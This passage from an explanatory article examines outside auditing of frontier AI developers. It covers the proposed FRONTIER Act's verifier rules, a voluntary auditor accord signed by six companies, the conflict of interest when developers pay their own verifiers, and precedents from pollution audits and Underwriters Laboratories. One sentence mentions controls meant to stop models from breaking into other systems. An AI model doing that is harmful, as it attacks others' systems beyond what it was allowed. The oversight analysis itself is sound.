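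The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own safety plans. Companies with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their plans and safeguards were good enough, since a developer can fully comply with a bad plan.

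Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether they do. One might expect a model to speed up drug discovery and think this justifies a small risk of a biological attack. Another might disagree, and a developer would prefer to hire the first. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

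### The auditors due by 31 December

The largest developers have agreed to hire outside auditors, though no law requires it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The auditors are to check whether the companies' controls work, including those meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.

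The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for those controls, so they will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. They also plan to develop best practices together, which means competitors will help decide what counts as adequate for all of them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not name a common auditor or testing method.

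The auditors will report to a committee of each company's board. This could help if managers have been hiding problems from directors, but it will help less if the directors also want a quick release. The agreement creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that dismissed a strict auditor would risk embarrassment and political trouble, but would not risk losing a licence.

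### Who pays the verifier?

Weil's main objection to private verifiers is that developers would usually choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped for favourable ratings on risky investments, and rating agencies that wanted their business had a reason to be generous. AI developers could shop for lenient verifiers in the same way.

Because there are few frontier developers, a verifier has more to lose by failing any one of them. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from each of five developers. If it fails one developer's model, that developer may move to a competitor, and the verifier would lose a fifth of its income. If it passes a dangerous model, the government may revoke its licence, and it would lose all $50 million. Passing the model is therefore the better financial choice unless the chance of revocation is above 20%. If the verifier earned the same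 $50 million from 100 small customers, that threshold would be 1%.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act would often require it to. The bill would also bar a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, although the developer could still pay for the audit. On revocation, Weil answers that a government able to judge the verifiers' work would hardly need them. This goes too far, because a small expert team could recheck a sample of models without examining them all. State inspectors rechecked a sample of the hospitals that Medicare's accreditors had inspected, and found many serious problems that the accreditors had missed.

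An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

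The researchers changed several rules at once, so they could not tell how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to measure than the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Even so, American legislators could copy the central fund and random assignment cheaply. Developers would probably object to showing their secrets to an auditor they had not chosen, but strict confidentiality rules could address much of that concern.

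Both sides cite Underwriters Laboratories, the testing organisation that tried to register pilots in the 1920s. It began in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned down and so needed to know which electrical products were dangerous. Weil argues that it earned its reputation while it answered to these insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but its mark is still widely trusted.

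Weil thinks UL certification works because people do not want a toaster that might burn their house down, so manufacturers benefit from a mark that customers trust. A company that rents an AI model has less reason to care whether the model might attack somebody else's computers. That is a strong argument against relying on customers, but it leaves out other reasons for UL's success. Workplace safety regulators require many electrical products to have approval from a recognised laboratory. UL also has thousands of customers, so losing one does it little harm. It can also test a toaster against a published standard by overheating it.

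UL's record with pilots is a warning for Connecticut and Ohio. Insurers stood to lose money if UL's judgments were wrong, but most pilots flew without its approval. A developer that expects to fail a voluntary check can also choose not to apply.
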